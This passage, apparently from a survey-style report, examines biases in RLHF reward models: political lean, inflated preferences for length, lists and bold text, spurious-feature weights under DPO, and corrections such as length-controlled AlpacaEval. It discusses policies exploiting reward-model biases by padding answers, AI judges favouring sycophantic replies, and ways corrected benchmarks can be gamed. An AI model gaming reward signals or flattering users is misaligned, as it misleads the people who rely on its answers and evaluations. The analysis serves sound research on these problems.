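The difference may come from the method. A reward model that gives similar scores to every option would produce nearly equal probabilities, and so would seem closest to the most divided group, even if it scored left-leaning statements slightly higher. Both studies used reward models from around 2023, apparently including two of the same ones, so they can't show whether current models favour either side.

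### Possible reasons for the lean

Fulay and colleagues used keywords to search the supposedly neutral facts for political content and checked the matches by hand. They found it in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of each of the others, and removed it before training. A second search with GPT-3.5 also found little. Leftover political content is therefore unlikely to explain the lean in 11 of 12 cases.

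Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. If false statements contained "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could give both lower scores. To test this, the team trained a simple model using only sequences of up to three words. Its political lean resembled that of the full reward models only on the generated facts, so wording may explain the lean on that dataset but probably not on the others. However, this model would miss differences in tone or sentence structure. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have written more convincing statements for the left than for the right, which would affect the results for every reward model. Using statements written by supporters of each side would help check this.

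If the models trained on facts lean left because the facts themselves favour the left, they should lean furthest left on topics where one side more often rejects established evidence. For each topic, the table gives the score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated by adding Fulay and colleagues' coefficient for the topic to their general one. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The columns use different scales, so sizes are comparable only within a column.

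| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on preferences lean strongly left on climate change, but those trained on facts hardly do. The fact-trained models lean furthest left on labour unions and clearly right on the death penalty, both of which involve values as well as facts. Better knowledge of the facts can't easily explain this pattern.

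Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is another possible cause. A base model may have learned to associate political positions with the style or subjects of reliable sources, and training it to reward truth could then reward those positions too. This would fit the finding that larger models lean further left, since they can learn more associations. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the general idea that reward models get some of their values from pretraining. But Fulay and colleagues did not train a comparison model to reward falsehoods. If such a model also leaned left, learning to reward truth could not be the cause.

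Findings on base models' politics also conflict. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which base models started further right and moved left after more training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations already leaned left, though generally less than those of chat models. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), GPT-3.5 took opposite positions on government assistance depending on how two questionnaires framed the issue.

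### Whether aligned models must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers can't remove the left-leaning bias of language models without giving up their goal of making them helpful, honest and harmless. In practice, being harmless means avoiding injury, unfairness and exclusion, which are the moral concerns that liberals emphasise. Developers' guidelines do not include concerns that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Being honest means following the best evidence, and denial of climate change or of the effectiveness of vaccines is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call this bias a problem are in effect arguing against alignment.

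The argument about honesty is sound for some questions, where accurate answers favour one party, as in the earlier example about falling crime. Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that rewarding truth increases the left lean because being truthful means accepting the scientific consensus. But in their data, the models trained on facts leaned only slightly left on climate change and favoured right-leaning statements on some other topics.

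The argument about harm is more open to dispute, because both sides of a political conflict usually appeal to harm. Opponents of the death penalty point to the harm done to the person executed, and supporters point to the victims of murders it might deter. A rule against harm doesn't settle which harm matters more. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-led governments to lower inequality and better public health. Even if those links are causal, they don't show that the left is right on any particular question, and conservatives may give more weight to other outcomes, such as economic growth or freedom from regulation.

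Anyone who claims that the lean is unavoidable also has to explain why some models don't have a clear one. Participants in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as roughly neutral on average, and a short instruction made other models seem more neutral. Hagendorff objects to such efforts, arguing that real neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm. That is a fair objection to Gemini's answer about Hitler, but a model can give the best arguments for and against the death penalty without being dishonest or ignoring harm.

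Other counterexamples are weaker. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* includes a model deliberately tuned to lean right, and its recommendations were mostly right-leaning. This shows that training can produce a right-leaning model, but not that the model remained as honest and harmless as others. The models that shifted right when a conservative asked the question don't refute Hagendorff either, because a model that tells people what they want to hear isn't being honest.

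Many of the researchers Hagendorff criticises worry more about models' influence on voters and public debate than about whether the models' opinions are mistaken. A model used by millions of people could influence an election even if its developers had good reasons for every position it took. Hagendorff's argument does little to address this concern, because showing that a value is defensible doesn't show that a company should promote it to everyone.

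Hall proposes that when the evidence is overwhelming, a model should say so, even if one party dislikes the answer. When the dispute is about values, the model should explain the trade-offs and present each side's case as its supporters would. Under this approach, a rater should mark down a one-sided answer on the death penalty but not a plain statement that vaccines work. Many questions, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment, fall between these two kinds, and Hall accepts that deciding when the evidence has settled a question is enormously difficult.

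## How reward models learn and enlarge these links

In preference data, raters usually favor one style over another by a modest margin, but a model trained on that data can favor the same style far more strongly. The preference can grow when a reward model turns the raters' choices into scores, and again when a policy is trained to maximize those scores.

### Modest leads in the data

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that structured answers won 65.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points in a Bradley-Terry model. Answers with jargon won 54.4%, a lead of 0.18 points. Longer answers fall between these two. They won 56% to 63% of comparisons in several open datasets, a lead of 0.24 to 0.53 points, according to figures from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

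### Tests with rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues took their training pairs from the Skywork collection and tested four reward models trained on it, along with three AI judges. They used 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Most of the questions came from real users or researchers, but the team generated the sycophancy questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o then turned the answers into RATE pairs, in which one version has more of the feature than the other.

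The paper measures skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority of three human raters. Suppose that, in a set of ten pairs, a model prefers the jargon version in pairs 1 to 5 and most raters prefer it in pairs 5 and 6. The model's skew is 50% and the human skew is 20%. Miscalibration is 50%, because the choices differ on pairs 1 to 4 and on pair 6.

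The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The models and people differed much more on length and jargon. The models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%, while the models preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. The reward models preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who preferred it about 50% of the time, while the AI judges preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

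Across the five features, the average correlation between the amount of a feature and human choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the choices of a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that ordinary training magnifies subtle patterns in the data. Their figures show that models and people disagree, but are weaker evidence of magnification. The win rate for structure rose from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% when models judged the rewritten pairs, but people showed a similar preference in those pairs, perhaps because little else distinguished the two versions. For jargon, the models' rate was lower than in the training data. Jargon may accompany expertise in natural answers, and the models apparently kept some of their preference for it when it added nothing, while people did not.

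The human sample also limits what the figures can show. With 100 pairs, the human skew of 33.7% for length has a 95% interval from about 24% to 43%. Chance could easily explain a gap of five points, but not one of 26. Agreement among the raters was also low. Each pair scores 1 if all three raters agreed and 2/3 if they split two to one. The average was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Many of the majority verdicts on these features may therefore be close to random, but miscalibration counts every disagreement with them as a mistake by the model. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters for that feature were the paper's own authors.

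This problem affects skew less, because random votes only pull the human figure towards 50%, so people may dislike padding more than the 33.7% figure shows. Given the two skews for jargon, reward models whose choices were unrelated to people's would have had a miscalibration of about 49%. The actual figure was above 50%, so the reward models evidently could not tell when people would welcome a technical term.

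RM-Bench, a benchmark with known right answers, can be used to compare the effects of style and correctness on a reward model's choices. It presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on Skywork data, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The reward model picked the right answer 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style, 87.6% when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and 42.4% when the wrong one did. In log-odds, style shifted the result by about 1.1 in either direction, compared with 0.9 for correctness alone. The style differences in RM-Bench are large, so an extra sentence or two would matter less.

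*One Bias After Another* found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, though not all of these biases favored longer answers. Some models trained on data curated against wordiness scored concise wrong answers above correct ones.

### Formatting patterns

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence of enlargement in *From Lists to Emojis*. They counted formatting patterns in 700,000 preference pairs, then tested FsfairX, an open-source reward model trained on those pairs. For each pattern, they took 200 answers that contained it, removed it, and had the reward model score both versions. Ties counted as half a win.

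| Pattern | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Win rate of the version with the pattern |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model's preference has the same direction as the difference in the data in all six rows, including the two where raters leaned against the pattern, but it is far stronger. If the two answers in a pair used each format independently, the answer with bold text would have won about 58% of the pairs in which only one had it, and the answer with emojis about 45%. These estimates are rough because answers to the same question probably resemble each other in format, which would make the raters' preferences somewhat stronger than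 these figures.

However, the size of a difference in the data doesn't predict the size of the preference. Lists and bold text had similar leads in the data, but the reward model's preference for bold text was much stronger. A model can even reverse the differences in its training data. UltraFeedback slightly favors bold text and slightly disfavors exclamation marks, but Zephyr, a model trained on it with direct preference optimization (DPO), scored versions with bold text lower in most pairs and versions with exclamation marks higher.

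Zhang and colleagues also measured how few pairs can create a preference. They deleted every UltraFeedback example with lists or bold text and trained a reward model on the rest. This model preferred lists in 51.0% of test pairs. Then they added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the list always marked as the chosen answer. Adding 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. Adding 0.70% raised it to 77.5%, and 1.40% to 79.5%. For bold text, adding 0.70% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88.0%.

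So few pairs probably suffice because the filtered data contained no other evidence about lists, and the two responses in each added pair differed only in that one used a list. The model could fit these pairs only by rewarding the list. In ordinary data, many other pairs contain lists, and in some of them the preferred response is the one without a list. Even so, a reward model that the team trained on unaltered UltraFeedback data preferred lists in 92.5% of test pairs and bold text in 89.0%.

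### Why training gives weight to a spurious feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an answer's score as a weighted sum of features. Causal features determine how good the answer is, and spurious ones only accompany quality in the training data. The analysis concerns DPO, but with β set to 1, the loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model. If differences in score stay small, a formula gives the weights that training would reach with unlimited data. For one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length, it reduces to

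weight on length = 2 × (v_A × m_L − c × m_A) / (v_A × v_L − c²)

Here m_L and m_A are the average differences in length and accuracy between chosen and rejected answers, v_L and v_A are the averages of the squared differences, and c is the average product of the two differences.

Moya and colleagues identify two causes of a nonzero weight on length and prove that either one is almost always enough to produce it. The first is mean spurious bias, where chosen answers are longer on average (m_L is not zero). The second is correlation leakage, where length and accuracy are correlated (c is not zero).

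The earlier example of 100 pairs shows what "almost always" leaves out. The raters there cared only about accuracy and picked the more accurate answer 80% of the time. The longer answer was more accurate in 60 pairs and won 56. If each difference counts as +1 or −1, then m_L is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, m_A is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, c is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and both v's are 1. The top of the fraction is

1 × 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0

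Both conditions hold, yet length gets no weight. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the terms can cancel, but treat this as an exceptional coincidence. Within their approximation, it happens whenever raters' choices depend on accuracy alone, because accuracy then fully explains any extra length in the chosen answers. The team's post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, includes the stronger claim that training puts weight on how good an answer looks even if the preferences perfectly match how good it is. The formula doesn't support this as a general rule.

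Length gets a positive weight only if chosen answers are longer than their accuracy explains. Suppose a slight preference for longer answers raises their wins from 56 to 60 in 100 comparisons, while the more accurate answer still wins 80. Length then gets a weight of 0.17 and accuracy 1.17. (Without the approximation, the weights are 0.26 and 1.35.) By itself, a correlation between length and accuracy lowers the weight on length. If accurate answers tend to be longer but chosen answers don't, the formula gives length a negative weight.

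Raters who don't prefer longer texts can still produce a reward model that scores longer texts higher, if the model is bad at recognising accuracy. In the same example, when a fact-checker was wrong about 10% of the pairs, length had a coefficient of 0.11. A reward model has to estimate accuracy from the text, and the one that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained ranked only 70.6% of equally styled pairs correctly. Length is easy to measure and partly compensates for the model's errors in judging accuracy. This may well be a common cause of length bias, and teaching raters to ignore length would not remove it.

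The order of learning can add to the effect. Near the start of training, each weight changes in proportion to the average difference m, so in the example the weight on length grows by 0.12 for every 0.60 that the weight on accuracy grows. Later steps would remove the weight on length. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that classifiers commonly fit simple spurious features faster than the features that matter, and proves this for a simplified model of training. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data (Zhang and colleagues used one), so training could end before it has fully corrected an early shortcut.

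More data of the same kind makes the weights more precise but doesn't change what they converge to. The weights cause errors when the relation between the features changes. Moya and colleagues showed this by training a small Llama model to choose between hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but details such as lobby size and the age of the building correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. Accuracy was 92% on hotels like those in the training data, 74% when the team removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. In a separate experiment with a simple neural network, accuracy on reversed pairs stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

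Length is much less closely tied to quality than lobby size was in this experiment, so the losses in ordinary preference data should be smaller. But a policy can weaken the relation between length and quality by learning to write long answers to every question. The reward model then still gives longer answers higher scores, even though length no longer separates careful answers from careless ones.

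### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may have biases before it sees any preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were moderate (d from 0.40 to 0.43). The original language models' probabilities for these words showed the same contrast.

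To separate the base model's influence from that of the preference data, the team trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference pairs. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. But two existing reward models still had a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved features of the base model.

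These results show that identical ratings can produce different reward models. But they measure preferences about values, using single words, so they don't show how much of a preference for length or lists comes from pretraining. A preference inherited from pretraining might also explain why Zhang and colleagues' filtered reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of test pairs after they had deleted every example of it, although with 200 pairs that figure is only just distinguishable from 50%.

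### From a bonus to a habit

When a policy is trained on these scores, the formula for the ideal policy implies that a bonus of b points multiplies the odds of a feature by exp(b/β), where β is again the penalty on drift. Suppose a reward model gives lists exactly the 0.64-point bonus that raters do, and the starting model uses a list in 30% of its answers, which is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If answers with and without lists are otherwise equally good, training changes the policy's use of lists as follows.

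| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with lists |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 24.5 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 602 | 99.6% |

The reward model in this example doesn't enlarge the raters' preference, but with β at 0.2, the policy behaves as if raters preferred lists 96% of the time instead of 65.5%. Other links grow in the same way. In the earlier example where 60% of raters leaned left, left-leaning answers led by only 0.16 points. A policy that started out evenly split would produce them 58% of the time with β at 0.5 and 83% with β at 0.1.

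The calculation depends on the size of the bonus, which a win rate or skew doesn't measure. A reward model that scored every list 0.01 points higher would have a skew of 100%, but with β at 0.5 it would raise the share of lists only from 30% to 30.4%. One that added 3 points in half of all cases and subtracted 0.01 points in the rest would have a skew of 50% but a large effect.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B models with DPO against several of their reward models. Answers with lists and bold text became more common each time, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. Methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers increased this formatting further. One round of such a method on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds increased it.

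One reason is that the team updated the starting point from which the penalty measures drift after each round. The penalty then applies only to the policy's latest drift, so each round can multiply the odds of a list again. With the 0.64-point bonus and β at 0.5, one ideal round would raise the share of lists from 30% to 61%, and three would raise it to 95%. The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained in rounds stopped well short of 95%.

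### Growth in length

Length varies by degrees, so its average shifts instead of its odds. Suppose the lengths of a starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the reward model adds w points per word. Multiplying the curve by exp(w × length / β) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre at

m + w × s² / β

If answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, a bonus of 0.002 points per word with β at 0.1 moves the average to 250 words. With a standard deviation of 100, the same bonus moves the average to 400. The shift depends on the variance because training can only raise the probability of answers the policy already sometimes produces.

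This also helps explain why style can change faster than substance. The average reward gained from a feature is (w × s)² / β. If length moves the score by 0.2 points per standard deviation and accuracy by 0.1, length adds four times as much reward, even if raters care about both. A model's answers to one question may differ widely in length but all make the same mistake, which leaves little variation in accuracy for training to reward.

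Growth in length isn't always due to a length bias, though. If the more accurate answers in the starting model's range also tend to be longer, the shift in average length becomes

(w × s² + w_A × covariance) / β

where w_A is the weight on accuracy and the covariance is between length and accuracy. Length can then grow even when w is zero.

Measured increases in answer length have often been large. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which policies wrote longer answers than their training data contained, and one in which training dramatically amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the preference data. Singhal and colleagues (2023) concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF relies on length to a surprising extent. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the model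 it started from. An evaluator that favours long answers would register such an improvement even if the answers were no better.

The problem persists in newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The model's average answer on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

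A weak preference could produce growth of this size. On Scale AI's Showdown, 100 extra tokens raised the log odds of winning by only about 0.06. Suppose a reward model learned exactly that preference, β was 0.1, and the starting model's answers to a prompt had a standard deviation of 400 tokens. The average would then rise by

0.0006 × 400² / 0.1 = 960 tokens

or from 1,171 to about 2,130. The standard deviation and β are guesses, so the calculation doesn't explain the Qwen result. But it shows that answers can nearly double in length without any exaggeration by the reward model.

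Most of the extra length in the Qwen run was probably unnecessary, at least for scoring well with the judge in Arena-Hard-Auto, though better content could account for some of it. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B's score on that benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8 after training with a correction for length, while its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, only seven more than before training. The paper describes the gains as comparable to or better than those from standard training.

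## Correcting the ratings

Developers can try to remove a bias from ratings before a reward model learns it. They can adjust the ratings statistically, change the form that raters fill in, or change who the raters are.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval contains 805 instructions. For each one, an AI judge compares a model's answer with that of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this rate was easy to inflate. The baseline model scored 64.3% against its own usual answers when prompted to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

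Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the weight on length. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline.

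The second step is to set d to zero, which removes the length term. The third is to predict the verdict on every instruction again and average the results. Suppose that for one instruction the length term is 0.6 and the other terms add up to −0.4. The regression predicts a win with probability σ(0.2), or 55%, with the length term and σ(−0.4), or 40%, without it.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Chatbot Arena's visitors also reward length, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had given length more credit than people do, not that length deserves no credit.

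Corrected win rates can still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it asked the model for. Dubois and colleagues used a cruder method, cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Penalizing large length weights reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

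### When longer answers are better

The correction removes the effect of everything that varies with length, including quality. Suppose a model and the baseline answer 200 questions. On 100 of them, the answers are equally long and equally good, and the model wins 50. On the other 100, the model adds a step that the reader needs, which makes its answers longer, and it wins 80. Its win rate is 65%, but the correction would lower it to 50%, removing the gain from the added step.

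A regression on these results gives the longer answers a bonus of ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. With the length term set to zero, it predicts 50% for every question, so the model gets no credit for the extra step. If the extra text were padding that the judge liked, the data would look the same and 50% would be the right answer. Adding "includes the step" to the regression wouldn't help, because the step appears in exactly the answers that are longer.

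Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared corrected win rates with people's choices. They prompted GPT-4 to write in three ways and prepared reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, so they could compare each answer with a reference of similar length.

| Prompt to GPT-4 | AI judge, raw | AI judge, length-controlled | People, usual reference | People, reference of similar length |
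|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues call length control unreliable because its corrected rates differ from people's choices against the usual reference by 7 to 24 points. But the correction estimates rates for answers of equal length, so the last column is a fairer comparison. The gaps there are about 6, 2 and 10 points, and they still suggest overcorrection because the corrected rates are too high for concise answers and too low for detailed ones.

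One reason may be a lack of suitable data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes long answers, there is little evidence of how its short answers would do.

When the references were of similar length, the AI judge's win rates were within about one point of people's. This method avoids the regression, but it assumes that writing a reference to a set length doesn't make it worse. It also can't show whether the question needed 150 words or 900.

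Later evidence from a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena also raises doubts about adjustment. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) adjusted the site's ranking for formatting, length and linguistic features such as vocabulary variety. This moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

If the adjustment had removed mainly bias, the new ranking would probably have agreed better with capability tests. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The first drop could easily be due to chance, and capability tests don't cover everything that users reasonably want. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings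 side by side.

A more cautious adjustment removes only the credit AI judges give to length beyond what people give. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated data by regressing the difference between AI and human scores on length. For each standard deviation of length, AI scores rose 0.23 points more than human scores. Subtracting that excess would keep any quality people find in longer answers, but also any length bias people share with the AI judge.

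### Forms for human raters

A rubric lists the criteria for a score, so it should leave less room for a general impression. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) gave teachers the same piece of second-grade writing, presented as the work of either a Black or a white child. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to place the version attributed to a white child at or above grade level. When teachers used a rubric with clearly defined criteria, Quinn found no evidence of bias.

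But a rubric can miss what makes one answer better than another. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with legal work, 51 lawyers scored some outputs with expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. The comparisons nearly reproduced the intended order of quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the rubric scores. Scoring with rubrics also took more than twice as long. On any single criterion, two outputs of different quality got the same points about three quarters of the time.

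The comparisons may owe much of this success to length. They favored the better output 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubrics, but Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the comparisons' lead over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the comparisons beat chance by about 6 points, not far above the rubrics' 4. The rubric scores may depend on length too.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend splitting a general rating into specific ones, such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". This assumes that raters can judge each criterion independently, but Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers couldn't always do so and marked irrelevant answers as less factual. In Wu and Aji's experiment, separate judgments helped GPT-4 penalize factual errors but did not help crowd workers.

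*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, along with a preference and written reasons for it. A reward model trained on all five scores reached 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone reached 93.0. The extra scores may still help a developer find out why an answer was preferred.

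The written reasons were less useful for training. A model trained to write out reasons before choosing scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained to give only the choice. The comparison doesn't show whether writing reasons made the raters more careful, because all of them had to do it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also required detailed reasons, but their raters still agreed about padding and flattery no more often than they would by chance.

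Wang and colleagues made raters pick a winner unless both answers were invalid, to stop them from staying neutral, but Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a forced answer from an unsure rater may not reflect any preference. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2-Preference, 45.5% still had a consistent winner. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons detect finer differences than scores do, but style is also most likely to decide the winner in these pairs.

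Fact-checking aids can remove the need for shortcuts, if raters use them. Hosking and colleagues told crowd workers to check facts online, but the workers still missed most errors in assertive answers. In the EMBER test, hedges barely affected the judgments of people who had a reference answer. The tasks were different, but supplying the facts seems more promising than asking raters to look them up.

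### Warnings and practice

Psychologists who study job appraisals have tested whether warning raters about bias makes their ratings more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to different kinds of training before they rated videotaped workers. One kind taught them about common errors such as the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every rating. It reduced the halo effect but did not make the ratings more accurate. Training in accurate rating improved accuracy, but people who got both kinds were less accurate than those who got accuracy training alone.

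In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) also found that training reduced the halo effect without improving accuracy. Stamovlis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, cites one possible explanation, that warnings replace one biased habit with another. For instance, a rater who has heard that similar scores are suspicious might vary a worker's scores even when the worker is equally good at everything.

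*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rater errors and accuracy. The correlation between length and ratings is a similar measure of error. If it fell after raters were warned about length, they might just have started to mark down long answers, including good ones.

Training that teaches raters a shared standard has a better record. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined the available studies in *Rater training revisited* and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. Raters of AI answers could practice on padded, terse and incomplete answers with agreed scores. Those scores need to be right, because every rater would learn any bias in them.

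### Instructions for AI judges

A short instruction to be neutral made models' political answers seem less slanted, but instructions have done less to stop AI judges from rewarding style. *Judging the Judges* tested several instructions on five models from 2024 and 2025. Adding a five-part rubric changed agreement with human preferences by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant.

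Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias more. The paper measures this bias as the share of verdicts favoring a formatted answer minus the share favoring a plain one with the same content. It fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No method reliably reduced the preference for longer answers across all the models.

Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% when it combined the rubric with reasoning and judged each pair in both orders. Its style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73, so a judge that agrees with people more often may still reward formatting.

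Models also remain biased when told directly to ignore style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told two open-weight models not to penalize grammar, informal language or nonstandard English. On a ten-point scale, the models still took an average of 1.9 and 1.2 points off essays rewritten in informal language, and 1.35 and 0.9 points off essays with non-native phrasing. They took off little or nothing in mathematics and programming. The study did not test the models without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced a larger penalty. In Ji and colleagues' test with research ideas, prompting judges to consider the influence of style helped by less than two percentage points.

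Mathematics and code give a judge something definite to check, and an answer key can do the same for other questions. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), newer AI judges using a rubric with an answer key did not favor long answers. Writing such a rubric requires knowing in advance what a good answer contains, which is realistic for an exam but harder for a request for advice or a poem.

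### Experts and balanced pools

Experts can spot errors that other raters miss. Wu and Aji's experts rated answers with major factual errors well below short correct ones, while crowd workers preferred the answers with errors. But length still seemed to influence Yang and colleagues' lawyers, even though they had a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers' time was also expensive, at an estimated $48,500 for about 3,000 judgments.

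Hiring more raters of the same kind reduces noise but not a bias they share. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of text and audio, found that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item.

Choosing raters from different groups can help when the groups have different biases. In Quinn's experiment, white teachers and female teachers were the most likely to mark down the Black child's writing, according to The Hechinger Report. Teachers of color showed no obvious bias, according to Edutopia. Teachers' measured racial attitudes did not predict their bias, so screening teachers with a questionnaire would have achieved little.

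In the earlier example with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters, the two groups' preferences for their own side canceled out. Suppose all of those raters also add half a point for the longer answer. When two answers have the same slant, the longer one then wins 62% of comparisons, whatever the mix of left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

Preferences that differ between groups cancel only if they point in opposite directions. If half the raters take a point off replies in AAE and the other half don't mind the dialect, AAE replies win 27% of comparisons in the first group and 50% in the second. Overall they win 38%, which still amounts to a penalty of 0.47 points.

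Members of a group may also share the prejudice against it. In the Montreal experiment of 1960, French-speaking listeners rated the same men higher when the men spoke English. A pool of raters with equal numbers of French and English speakers would still have had that bias.

### Keeping disagreement

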